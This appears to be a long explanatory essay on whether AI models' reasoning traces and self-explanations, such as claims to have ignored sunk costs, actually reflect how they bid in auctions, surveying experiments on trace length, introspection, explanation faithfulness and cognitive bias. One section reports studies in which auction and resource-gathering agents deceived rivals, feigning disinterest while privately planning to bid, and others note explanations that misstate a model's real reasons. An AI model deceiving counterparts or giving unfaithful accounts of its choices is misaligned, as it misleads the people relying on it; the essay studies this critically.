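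If an item is worth $100, a bid of $40 that wins 30 per cent of the time earns $18 on average, a bid of $60 that wins 60 per cent of the time earns $24, and a bid of $80 that wins 85 per cent of the time earns $17. The best of these bids is $60, although $80 is more likely to win.

The researchers built 216 problems of this kind from the closing prices of eBay auctions for hand-held computers, games consoles and watches, and another 216 from AuctionNet, a simulated advertising market. Each prompt included the formula and the estimates that an ordinary calculator program would need to solve the problem. They made the task this easy so that when a model did worse than the calculator, they could search its trace for the mistake. The bidders had no earlier losses, so the results concern how bids depend on traces, not how they depend on sunk costs.

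To score a bid, the researchers worked out its expected profit in a separate set of auctions and divided it by that of the best bid on the menu. The calculator averaged 0.981 on the eBay problems (its estimates came from other auctions, so it was not perfect), and random choice averaged 0.711. The main measure is how much of the distance between a model's score without a trace and the calculator's score the trace makes up:

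gap recovered = (score with trace − score without trace) ÷ (calculator's score − score without trace).

Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning (Phi-mini) scored 0.718 without a trace and 0.829 after a trace of 768 tokens, recovering 0.111 of a possible 0.263, or 42 per cent. The percentage is calculated from each model's own score without a trace, so it measures what writing the trace adds and can't be used to rank the models as bidders.

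Without a reasoning trace, all six models scored between 0.718 and 0.775 on the eBay problems, not much better than choosing at random. A trace of up to 256 tokens barely raised most models' scores. With up to 768 tokens, the models recovered 42 to 85 per cent of the gap. Five of them also ran with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which they seldom reached, and recovered 91 to 100 per cent.

The experimenters set the length of the trace and kept the problems the same. This intervention is the best evidence from auctions that models can need written reasoning to bid well. The choice of models may have enlarged the effect. All six learned to reason at length before answering, so demanding an immediate answer may harm them more than it would harm a model that usually answers at once.

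### Losses that the experimenters caused

At 768 tokens, a good part of the remaining loss came from the token limit rather than from how the models reasoned. The limit was the main reason Alibaba's three Qwen models and the small DeepSeek-8B lost. In one trace, the smallest Qwen model had found that option A was the best so far when the limit stopped it halfway through option E. It answered C, the highest bid on the menu. When the researchers let the same trace continue, the model finished E and chose A.

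The other problem was how the researchers asked for the answer. These models end their reasoning with a special marker and then reply. At first, the researchers asked for the letter of the chosen option without inserting that marker, which badly misrepresented Phi-mini. When its trace named a choice, that choice was the best option 94 per cent of the time, but the letter it then gave was the best option only 55 per cent of the time. When the researchers inserted the marker first, the letter matched the trace in 95 per cent of cases. The share of the gap recovered rose from 42 to 84 per cent on the eBay problems and from 24 to 81 per cent on AuctionNet.

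| Model | Gap recovered at 768 tokens, reasoning left open | At 768 tokens, reasoning closed first | When the model stops by itself (limit 4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 85% | 91% | 99% |
| Phi-mini | 42% | 84% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 77% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72% | 86% | 100% |
| Granite-8B | 65% | 70% | not run |

In the first version of the experiment, Phi-mini's letters often didn't match its traces, mostly because the experimenters asked for the letter too early. The mismatch made it look as if the model often ignored its own reasoning. A study of sunk-cost statements could make the same mistake and wrongly count a trace as a justification that had no effect on the bid.

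### Passing over the best bid

Khaleti and colleagues wrote programs to read the profit figures in the traces, and they traced each model's loss at 768 tokens to four causes:

- The model never wrote down the value of the best option.
- It miscalculated, so that its own figures favoured another option.
- Its figures put the best option first, but it had not finished the list, and it chose another option.
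- Its figures put the best option first, it had finished the list, and it still chose another option.

Arithmetic errors accounted for at most 5 per cent of the loss in five of the models, or at most 17 per cent if every doubtful figure is counted as a miscalculation. In IBM's Granite-8B, they accounted for 22 to 45 per cent. The last cause, which the researchers call passing over, accounted for 18 to 82 per cent of the loss on the eBay problems when they left the reasoning open, and for 5 to 62 per cent when they closed it first.

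Granite-8B is the clearest case, because neither the token limit nor the way it was asked for an answer explains its losses. It nearly always stopped by itself before 768 tokens, and the answer in its trace usually matched the letter it gave. More than half of its loss came from not choosing the option with the highest profit by its own calculations. It calculated the profits, named the wrong option in the trace, and then gave that option as its answer. A model that can fail to use a figure it calculated for the same decision a few lines earlier can also fail to use a general remark about sunk costs.

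The four models that had mainly run out of room, by contrast, recovered 99 to 100 per cent of the gap once they could finish. If they still passed over anything in their traces, it had almost no effect on their results. The study tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, and it does not show that models in general ignore their traces.

The wrong answers also leaned towards the highest bid on the menu. For DeepSeek-8B and the Qwen models, that bid made up 40 to 48 per cent of the wrong answers on the eBay problems, against about 18 per cent if they had picked a wrong option at random. The researchers shuffled the options, so its position in the list cannot explain this. The lean persisted when they closed the reasoning first. On AuctionNet, it was about as strong for the two larger Qwen models but weak for DeepSeek-8B. Khaleti and colleagues compare it to a pull towards the option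 most likely to win. Across all six models, wrong answers on the eBay problems cost the bidder 7 to 17 per cent of the profit that the calculator's bids would have earned.

In the dollar auction, a tendency like this could make a model raise too often at every price, from the first bid onwards. An observer who saw only the later raises might mistake them for the sunk-cost fallacy. If the model then wrote that it had ignored sunk costs, the statement would be true, because it would have made the same bad bid with no sunk costs. Distinguishing this tendency from the fallacy requires knowing how the model bids when its sunk costs are small or zero.

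To test whether asking for better traces would help, the researchers added an instruction to end with a list of each option's expected profit and then choose the largest. For three models, the share of the gap recovered changed by no more than 5 percentage points in either direction. For Qwen3-8B it fell by 22 points, largely because the longer lists did not fit within the 768-token limit.

Checking the traces worked better. A program read the figures in each trace and flagged every bid that did not agree with them. When the researchers replaced the flagged bids with the calculator's, the share of the gap recovered on the eBay problems rose to between 84 and 100 per cent. An operator could use a similar check in the dollar auction, flagging a model that raises even though its trace puts p at 0.04 and the threshold at 0.10. The check would miss an estimate of p that the model had made up to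 fit a decision it had already taken. It also could not test the statement "I ignored sunk costs", which contains no figure to compare with the bid.

### Wording that changes bids

Khaleti and colleagues mainly varied how much the models wrote. Shah and colleagues instead ran second-price auctions with GPT-4 models from OpenAI and added one of six passages to the end of the rules the models read. One passage walked the bidder through what would happen if it bid more or less.

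Game theorists call such changes deviations, and thinking them through shows why the best strategy in a second-price auction is to bid your value. Bidding above your value wins you extra auctions only when the price is higher than the item is worth to you, and the extra auctions you lose by bidding below it are all ones you could have won at a profit.

Without any of the passages, the bids followed this rule only loosely. Shah and colleagues measured the fit with R², which is 1 when every bid equals the bidder's value and falls as the bids move away from it. The passage about deviations raised R² from 0.48 to 0.84, and telling the bidders the best strategy raised it to 0.95. When the researchers falsely told them to bid half their value, R² fell to −0.83, a worse fit than predicting the average bid every time. Some of the misled bidders raised their bids in later rounds but never reached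 the best strategy.

Other wording that might have helped had mixed effects. Describing the auction as a rising price, with the bidder dropping out when the price reaches its bid, almost eliminated bids above value, but it reduced R² to 0.30 because bids below value were further off. Encouraging the bidder to be neutral about risk reduced R² to 0.40.

Shah and colleagues have since revised the paper heavily. The current version is the comparison of five models with human bidders described earlier, and it focuses only on the rising-price description. That description does better than it did in the earlier version. It helped two of the three large models in the main comparison, and it cut the average error of a fourth model, Google's Gemma-3-27B, from 26.3 to 13.5 per cent. The large model it did not help was already the closest to bidding its value. The two versions used different models and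 measures, and the current one mentions changes to the prompts' wording, so it is hard to say why the results differ. The jump from 0.48 to 0.84 is best read as a result for one set of prompts and some old models.

The current version also contains a comparison that favours the second view. In first-price auctions, where a bidder should bid below its value, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before each decision, came within about 0.1 per cent of the theoretical bid on average. The three large models that do not reason this way were off by 24 to 28 per cent. But GPT-5-mini differs from them in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than results from changing the length of one model's trace. In auctions with a rising price, GPT-5-mini wrote out the best strategy but produced no bid, because it never completed the step-by-step procedure for staying in or dropping out.

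These experiments show that words in the input can change bids, sometimes by a lot, but not that any particular sentence will. For example, Zhu and colleagues' instruction to think about the worst case changed the plans but had no detectable effect on the bids. Even a plan that does affect the bid may not accurately reflect the reasons for it. Shah and colleagues found that bidders who had the right advice but departed from it slightly described themselves in their plans as testing the advice. That may be why they departed from it, or the models may have composed the explanation to fit a small error.

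A sentence that a model writes for itself also differs from a passage in the prompt, which introduces an idea the model might not have considered, such as trying out deviations. The model writes its own sunk-cost statement in response to a prompt that might have led it to the same bid anyway. It may write "the $1.80 is gone either way" because it was already about to compare p with 0.10, in which case it would have made the comparison without writing the sentence.

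But models usually choose their words with some randomness, so another model might write the sentence only in some runs, and make the right comparison only in those runs. In a single run, the two models' traces could be identical, and a researcher could tell the models apart only by changing the sentence.

Adding "treat money already committed as lost" to the prompt may well change the model's bids. That would show that the model can use the idea when someone supplies it, but not whether it was using the idea earlier, when it wrote much the same words without being told to.

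## The view that models can report what drives their choices

An operator could also ask a model how much its past losses affect its bids. A third view of sunk-cost statements holds that the answer can be informative even if the model wrote nothing before it bid.

Some defenders of this view believe that a model has some access to its own decision process, so it can describe that process better than an outsider could. Others claim only that a model's explanations help readers predict its later choices. That could be true even if the model had no access to how it decides.

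### Preferences that the experimenters chose

Researchers normally can't check a model's account of its preferences because they don't know what those preferences are. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues avoided this problem by giving two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, preferences the researchers had invented.

They set up 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed in five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character preferred the option with the higher score:

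score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅,

where each a is the option's value for one attribute, on a common scale, and each w is the weight of that attribute.

Suppose Macbeth has a weight of −60 for floor area and 80 for ceiling height, and two condos differ only in these two features. On a scale from 0 to 1, condo A has a floor area of 0.9 and a ceiling height of 0.2, which add −54 + 16 = −38 to its score. Condo B has 0.3 and 0.5, which add −18 + 40 = 22, so Macbeth chooses condo B, the smaller one with the higher ceiling.

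The researchers then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. Each example gave the two options and the character's choice, but not the weights. To find out what the models had learned, they had the models make 50 new choices for each character and calculated the weights that best accounted for those choices. These weights correlated with the original random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

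In separate conversations, they told each model to imagine making one of these decisions and to report only the weight it was putting on each attribute, not its choice. They did this ten times for each character and averaged the answers. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the model's choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

Because the weights were random, general knowledge was no help. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. When the researchers put the same questions to the original models, without the extra training, the answers had almost no correlation with the trained models' weights (0.10 and −0.01). The trained models also could not work out their weights by looking back at their choices, since those were in other conversations. The reports therefore pass the test that Nisbett and Wilson set for people, because they are more accurate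 than an outsider's guess. (An outsider with a record of the choices would not have to guess, of course. He could calculate the weights as the researchers did.)

A correlation of 0.54 still leaves a lot of error. If the real weights ranged evenly from −100 to 100, someone who guessed zero every time would typically be off by about 58 points, and making the best possible use of reports this accurate would only reduce that to about 49. A model that says "I ignored sunk costs" is in effect reporting a weight of exactly zero on past losses. If that report were no more accurate than these, the real weight could still be quite large in either direction.

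### Training models to report better

In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation the researchers know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

Although the models had learned the original random weights imperfectly, the researchers used those weights as the "correct" reports in this training. They did so because the models' departures from the weights probably leaned towards ordinary tastes, such as a liking for larger condos. Rewarding models for reporting those departures could have improved their scores just by teaching them to describe ordinary tastes.

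The third experiment used 100 new characters for whom the researchers had installed no preferences, so a model choosing between two cereals for Jean Valjean relied on whatever it already assumed about him. Training on reports about the old characters also helped with the new ones, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result matters most for bidding because nobody will have deliberately installed a real bidder's habits.

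It is also harder to interpret, because a model's assumptions about what Jean Valjean likes come from general knowledge, so an outsider might guess them fairly well. The training may partly have taught the models to put general knowledge into the right numbers. Because all the reports concern characters, the experiments don't show whether a model knows how it bids when it isn't playing a role. They also cover only decisions that weigh one attribute against another.

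### Looking inward or recalling a fact

Plunkett and colleagues say that training a model to make Macbeth's choices may have taught it, as a side effect, to describe his preferences. They do not claim that the models introspected. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) also raises the possibility that an accurate report comes from a stored fact about the model's preferences and not from monitoring its decision process. Similarly, a person can know that she always votes for the same party without observing her thoughts as she votes.

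*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) makes the side effect look likely. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to start its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words. They then asked it questions like "What will my first word likely be?" This training had included no such questions, but the model had learned to answer them, at least when it could reply only with one of the 50 words the researchers had used. They conclude that the model had come to treat the answer to a prompt as the answer to questions about that prompt as well.

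*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets this kind of evidence more favourably. It cites Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to prefer risky gambles and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. It also cites Wang and colleagues, who got the same self-description when training could change the model only by adding a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers, to its internal activity. The paper takes this as a sign that the self-knowledge is at least partly introspective. But a vector that pushes a model towards risky gambles might also push it towards words about risk. The model's self-description would then match its choices without being a report on them.

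If "I ignore sunk costs" is a stored description, a model may produce it even on the one occasion when a loss swayed its bid, whereas a model that monitored its decision could detect the exception.

### Installing a sensitivity to past losses

Researchers could give a model a known sensitivity to past losses in much the same way. They would invent many bidders in the dollar auction and give each its own L, which measures how strongly past losses affect that bidder. A bidder with a standing bid of s dollars would raise when p, the rival's chance of quitting, exceeded 0.10 − Ls. L would be zero for some bidders, positive for others, and negative for the rest, who would quit more readily the more they had lost. The model would learn from examples that gave s, p and the bidder's choice but did not mention L or sunk costs.

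| Bidder | L | When p = 0.04 | When p = 0.16 | Accurate report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thor | 0 | Quits at $0.80 and at $1.80 | Raises at $0.80 and at $1.80 | Past losses make no difference |
| Macbeth | 0.05 | Quits at $0.80, raises at $1.80 | Raises at $0.80 and at $1.80 | Past losses keep him bidding |
| Jean Valjean | −0.05 | Quits at $0.80 and at $1.80 | Raises at $0.80, quits at $1.80 | Past losses make him stop sooner |

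Macbeth and Valjean each differ from Thor in only one of the four cases they face, so the examples would have to cover many values of p and s.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses Plunkett and colleagues' setting to compare the preferences the experimenters intended, those the model's choices reveal and those it reports. The auction experiment would need all three. If the researchers intended the model to bid for Macbeth with an L of 0.05 but it learned to use an L of zero, a report of zero would be accurate even though the training had failed.

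General knowledge would be harder to rule out than it was with condos, because textbooks advise every bidder to ignore sunk costs. A model that said past losses make no difference to anybody would be right about Thor by luck. The informative cases are therefore bidders like Macbeth and Valjean, whose losses do affect their bids. If the model wrote that they had ignored sunk costs too, the sentence would be a stock phrase. If it wrote this only about bidders like Thor, a reader could learn from the sentence whether a bidder's losses affected his bids.

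Even the better result would support only the independence claim, not the causal claim, because thinking about sunk costs was not part of the rule that generated Thor's choices.

### Judging explanations by the predictions they allow

When researchers haven't installed a preference in a model, they often judge its explanations by their simulatability, which is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's choices in new cases.

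*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can use GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations to predict the models' answers to related questions. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is also hard to find in Casablanca, but it said the opposite.

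For each explanation, the researchers had language models write new questions, kept those whose answer followed from the explanation, and counted how often the model that had given the explanation gave that answer. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, people using the explanations predicted the model's answers correctly about 77 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 per cent for GPT-4. Explanations written before the answer were no better overall than those written after it. How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation (0.012) with how well it predicted the model's answers.

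As a check, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and the share of correct predictions fell from 83 to 38 per cent. The measure is therefore sensitive to bad explanations. But they did not measure how well people would have predicted the same answers without an explanation. Random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right, and someone who has seen the model's first answer may do better than that, so it is hard to tell how much the explanations contributed.

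Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured that contribution for 18 models from five families. They used seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, incomes, employee turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. A model might read a description of a patient, judge whether he has heart disease and explain its answer. The researchers then picked another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. Five other models saw the original case and the first model's answer to it. They predicted the first model's answer to the new case, once with its explanation of the original answer and once without.

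The main measure is how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

For Claude Opus 4.5, the predictors' accuracy rose from 74.0 to 81.4 per cent, closing 28 per cent of the 26-point gap to perfect accuracy. Across the 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the share of the gap closed ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Mayne and colleagues also counted the explanations they call highly misleading, meaning those that led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

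| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Share of possible improvement | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

GPT-5.2 gave one of the misleading explanations in a moral dilemma where a car would kill four men if it drove straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight and cited a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

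Across the moral dilemmas, explanations achieved only 6 per cent of the possible improvement in predictions, compared with 43 per cent for diabetes, and several smaller models' explanations made predictions worse. Like GPT-5.2's principle, a sunk-cost statement cites a respectable general rule. This is a reason not to assume that sunk-cost statements would improve predictions as much as explanations of a diagnosis, though it doesn't show that they are as unreliable as GPT-5.2's principle.

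For the Qwen models, whose full reasoning traces the researchers could see, the explanations addressed to the user helped the predictors more than the traces did. The traces were more than five times as long, so the predictors may have had trouble finding the important parts.

### What a reader could have guessed anyway

Some of the improvement came from correcting a common mistake. Predictors that had not seen a model's explanation often expected its answer to change between the two cases when it stayed the same. One predictor, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, made this mistake 35 per cent of the time without the explanation and 18 per cent with it. The two strongest predictors made it less often even without explanations, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

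A sunk-cost statement could help readers in the same way, because it implies that the bid would not change after a larger loss. Readers who already expected that would learn nothing, even if the statement were true.

To test whether there is anything special about a model explaining itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced its explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The substitutes worked almost as well. The share of the possible improvement they achieved was 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 models, down from 35.9 with the models' own explanations, and 33.2 per cent for Google's Gemma 3 models, down from 35.0. The other three families were in between. So another model that saw only the question and the answer could supply roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

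The remaining tenth is small, but it appeared in every model family. Mayne and colleagues attribute it to self-knowledge that an outsider does not have. The Gemma models write no separate reasoning trace, so their advantage cannot come from having seen one.

A model's explanation might predict its later answers better than another model's explanation would, even if the model has no view of its decision process, because the same belief can shape both the explanation and the answers. For example, a model that believes age matters a great deal in heart disease will probably say so when it explains one diagnosis and rely on that belief when it makes the next. Similarly, a model that has learned the textbook view of sunk costs might both state the rule and follow it, even if the statement isn't a record of how it chose a particular bid.

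### People gained more confidence than accuracy

Mayne and colleagues used models as the readers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people, most of whom used language models often. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 answered no. People then predicted what GPT-4 would answer if somebody had modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

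With the explanations, participants' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, though practice may account for some of that. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In some cases, an explanation turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. One participant read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred what it would say about police officers.

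The study also used language models as judges, and their results look far better. On one set of questions, the explanation raised GPT-3.5's accuracy in predicting GPT-4's answers from 48 to 81 per cent, but mostly because GPT-3.5 guessed more often. The judges could decline to guess, and this measure counts declining as an error. GPT-3.5 guessed on 57 per cent of the questions without the explanation and 91 per cent with it. When it did guess, it was right 84 per cent of the time without the explanation and 88 per cent with it.

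Like these people, an operator who reads that a bidder ignored sunk costs may become much more confident about how it will bid next, but hardly any better at predicting it.

### Predicting a bid without explaining it

The main objection to simulatability is that an explanation can predict choices well without describing their cause. The one-line program from earlier compares p with 0.10 and prints "I ignored sunk costs", but it never considers sunk costs. A reader who believes the printed sentence will still expect the same choice at $0.80 and at $1.80, and will always be right. If the sentence removes every error the reader would otherwise have made, it scores 1 on Mayne and colleagues' measure, a score they describe as perfectly faithful.

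An explanation can also name a real cause of the model's choices but predict them badly. If the thought "ignore sunk costs" weakens the effect of past losses without removing it, the model may still raise its bid when its statement, taken literally, implies that it would quit.

Simulatability can therefore test the independence claim but not the causal claim. Hong and Roth write that explanations can improve predictions even if the model made them up after its decision. To test the independence claim, the new cases have to vary the amount lost. If they vary only the prize or the rival, readers may predict every bid correctly without learning anything about sunk costs.

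Defenders of the measure can reply that users often need to predict what a model will do. An operator leaving an agent alone in a long auction wants to know whether it will keep raising its bids as its losses grow. If the agent's statements have reliably predicted this in the past, it may not matter to the operator whether a thought or a habit produced the bids. Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict how the model will behave in related cases, and they consider this the main way explanations benefit users.

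The reply is convincing for cases close to the ones somebody has tested. An operator who has checked an agent's statements against its bids after losses of one or two dollars knows much less about how it will bid after losing fifty. He also needs to know what causes the bids if he plans to change the agent, for example by turning off its reasoning traces to save money. If the bids come from a habit, they should stay the same, but if they depend on reminders in the trace to ignore sunk costs, the agent may start chasing its losses.

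### Bidders that call their own tactics deceptive

The difference between prediction and cause matters especially when a model reports a motive. *Do Language Models Deceive?*, a study from the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, tested several advanced models in art auctions. It reports deceptive behaviour in 44 per cent of competitive interactions, although nobody had told the models to deceive. The models labelled their own tactics as, for example, false disinterest and strategic misdirection, and their private reasoning differed from their public statements.

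If a bidder tells its rivals that a painting does not interest it, writes privately that the painting is worth $10,000, and then bids, anyone who has both texts can see that the public remark was misleading. The label "strategic misdirection" adds that the bidder made the remark in order to mislead. That is a causal claim, and it could be wrong in the same way as the claim that a bidder quit because it had set its losses aside. Feigned indifference is a familiar auction tactic, so a model could supply the label from general knowledge, regardless of what caused the remark.

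Such a label may still help predict behaviour. If bidders that report feigning disinterest usually go on to bid, an auctioneer can plan for it. But to the extent that the 44 per cent relies on the models' own labels, it measures how often they described their conduct as deceptive, which may differ from how often they set out to deceive. To test whether a bidder meant to deceive, the experimenters could tell it that no rival will hear its remarks. If it still claimed to have no interest in the painting, misleading its rivals was probably not the reason.

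Admitting to deception does not make a bidder look good, so there is less reason to suspect that the model added the admission to justify its choice than there is with a sunk-cost statement. But a model asked to classify its tactics has to give them some label, so the design of the test may affect the results. Shi, Zhang and colleagues investigated this in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, using GPT-5.4 agents that gathered resources and talked to one another, with prompts that never mentioned deception or strategy. They found deception in 28.65 per cent of messages when the agents' goals were fully aligned, but in only 21.65 per cent when the agents were competing. If the agents deceived mainly to gain an advantage, we would expect more deception when they were competing. Either they had some other reason, or the measure also counted messages that were wrong or incomplete for ordinary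 reasons.

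## Whether money already spent changes what models choose

If past spending never affects a model's choices, all its independence claims are true. The causal claim is then harder to believe, because a model without the bias has nothing to correct. It could still be true if the model avoids the bias only because its reasoning includes a reminder to ignore past spending.

Researchers usually test for sunk-cost bias by describing the same decision twice, once with a past investment and once without, and comparing how often the subject chooses to continue. If 60 per cent continue in the first version and 25 per cent in the second, the effect is 0.35. Most tests on models involve business projects, and hardly any involve auctions.

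### What past spending does to people

Augenblick's *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* describes an experiment in which Arkes and Blumer (1985) gave randomly chosen people an unexpected discount on theatre season tickets. Those who paid full price went to more shows. Because the discount was assigned at random, the difference cannot be due to keener theatregoers being willing to pay more.

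Augenblick studied an auction that resembles Shubik's. In a penny auction, each bidder pays a nonrefundable fee for every bid (75 cents on the site he studied). The bid makes her the leader and adds a little time to a countdown. If nobody else bids before the clock runs out, she buys the item at the current price, which starts at zero and typically rises by a penny with each bid. The fees she has already paid are sunk, so whether she bids again should depend only on the value of the item, what she would still have to pay and the chance that everyone else will stop.

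His records cover 166,000 auctions on the site Swoopo. In theory, bidders should break even on the average bid, but the company's profit margins averaged more than 50 per cent. When it auctioned cash, it took in about twice the face value. A taste for gambling or for winning could explain some of this, but it should make people overbid from the start, whereas a sunk-cost bias should grow as they spend more on fees. Bidding was close to the theory's prediction early in an auction and moved further from it later, until a 75-cent bid returned only 18 to 24 cents on average.

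Augenblick also followed individuals through several auctions and found that the more a person had spent in an auction, the less likely she was to leave it. He roughly estimates that a player who has spent an extra dollar acts as if the prize were worth just over a dollar more, though he warns that this estimate may be too high. In the dollar auction, a bidder with that bias and a standing bid of $1.80 would raise if she saw about a 4% chance of winning, while an unbiased bidder would need a 10% chance.

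Money spent in other recent auctions made very little difference, and among the most experienced players the bias almost disappeared. Some studies of people have found no bias at all. Augenblick mentions a trial in Zambia in which an unexpected discount on a water-cleaning chemical did not change how much people used it. The human bias evidently varies with setting and practice, so any single figure for people is only a rough basis for judging models.

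### A model that showed no effect

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested for sunk-cost bias in gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. The test was part of PsyAgentBench, a collection of classic psychology experiments rewritten for language models.

The prompts described a business project and asked whether to continue it. Some named the psychology experiment, while others presented the task as routine work. Some used a textbook scenario and others an invented one, in case the model had memorised the usual answer. The prompts also gave the model a warm and cooperative persona, a sceptical and independent one, or none. This made twelve combinations, or cells, with 160 scored responses in each. Bose measured how much more often the model chose to continue when the prompt included a sentence about prior investment.

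The difference was exactly 0.000 in nine of the twelve cells. In the other three it was 0.006, −0.013 and −0.019, or one, two and three responses out of 160. All three used the sceptical persona, and in two of them the model continued slightly less often after past spending. Bose puts the effect in people at about 0.35.

These are the clearest published figures on how past spending affects a model's choices. Taken at face value, they mean that gpt-oss-120B could say "I ignored sunk costs" after each of these decisions and be right about the independence claim. They don't settle the causal claim, because the model reasons in writing before it answers and may have avoided the bias only because it warned itself about it in that reasoning.

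### Choices with no room to move

The prompts may also have made the choice too easy. According to Bose, the prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. If the model quit every time for that reason, a past investment would have needed a strong effect to change even one answer, a problem psychologists call a floor effect.

Bose's paper gives the differences between the two versions but not how often the model continued in either. Anyone could calculate this from the trial records, which Bose describes as public. The differences alone suggest a floor effect. Bose ran the model with moderate randomness so that its answers could vary. If it had continued half the time in both versions, the two counts would have differed by chance in about 19 out of 20 cells. Even if it had continued once in a hundred times, they would have differed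 in about three out of four. They differed in only three out of twelve, so the model must have given almost the same answer every time, at least within each scenario.

Another of Bose's experiments shows how such uniform answers can hide an effect. People tend to prefer a sure outcome when the options are described as gains, and a gamble when the same options are described as losses. With ordinary prompts, gpt-oss-120B chose the sure outcome almost every time under both descriptions, with a difference of 2.0 percentage points. When the prompt named the experiment, the model chose the sure outcome 99.4 per cent of the time for gains and 37.5 per cent for losses, a difference of 61.9 points. A researcher who used only the ordinary prompts might have concluded that describing the options as gains or losses could not affect this model's choices.

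The same comparison also makes the sunk-cost result somewhat more convincing. Naming the experiment had an even larger effect in a test of conformity, where scripted participants gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The model never went along with them under ordinary prompts, but it did so 83.3 per cent of the time when the prompt said this was the famous conformity experiment. Naming the sunk-cost experiment changed nothing, so the model does not simply act out whatever bias a prompt mentions. The name may have had no effect because textbooks nearly always mention sunk costs with the advice to ignore them, so the name itself works as a warning.

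The comparison with people is also inexact, because the figure of 0.35 summarises earlier research that used other materials, and nobody gave Bose's prompts to human subjects. People who read that quitting was more cost-effective might also have shown a smaller bias. Bose suggests that models may lack the loss aversion, pride and regret that keep people committed, but adds that this kind of experiment cannot establish that.

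### Results from other models

Bose tested sunk costs on only one model. The main reason to think the result applies to other models is Pagliaro's *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested eight models for eleven biases. According to Bose, Pagliaro used paired prompts with and without the feature that should trigger the bias, and found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects in all eight models.

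Pagliaro also found that, for most of the biases, the uncertainty due to prompt wording was larger than the statistical uncertainty. An effect that is weak on average across several wordings could therefore still be strong with one of them. An operator's prompt is a single wording, perhaps one that no researcher has tested.

An earlier and larger survey, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), found a small effect in the same direction as in humans. It tested 20 models for 30 biases with pairs of management decisions, using a scale from −1 to 1 on which random answers average about zero. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.12 on escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action, compared with 0.60 on anchoring (letting an arbitrary number influence an estimate) and 0.48 on the effect of describing options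 as gains or losses.

Two of their other tests gave results strongly opposite to the human pattern. These covered the preference for leaving things as they are and the disposition effect, which is people's tendency to keep investments that have lost value and sell those that have gained. On average, the models preferred to make a change in both tests. A model with that preference might abandon a losing position too readily and describe this as avoiding the sunk-cost fallacy. In the notation used earlier, its L could be negative.

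Some tests never vary the past spending. *Heuristics and Biases in AI Decision-Making* (Saeedi, Goodarzi and Canbaz, 2024) gave sunk-cost problems to three models, repeated the prompts, and sorted the answers into those based on careful reasoning and those that followed a simple rule of thumb. It also searched the models' explanations for words associated with each bias. By the study's scoring, Google's Gemma 2 handled sunk costs better than GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1.

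This shows that a model can give the textbook answer and use the textbook vocabulary, but not whether it would have chosen differently without the past cost. A model that always prefers to stop would do well whether or not past costs affected its choices. The explanations also need to be read with caution, because in several cases Llama 3.1 gave one answer and then argued for the other.

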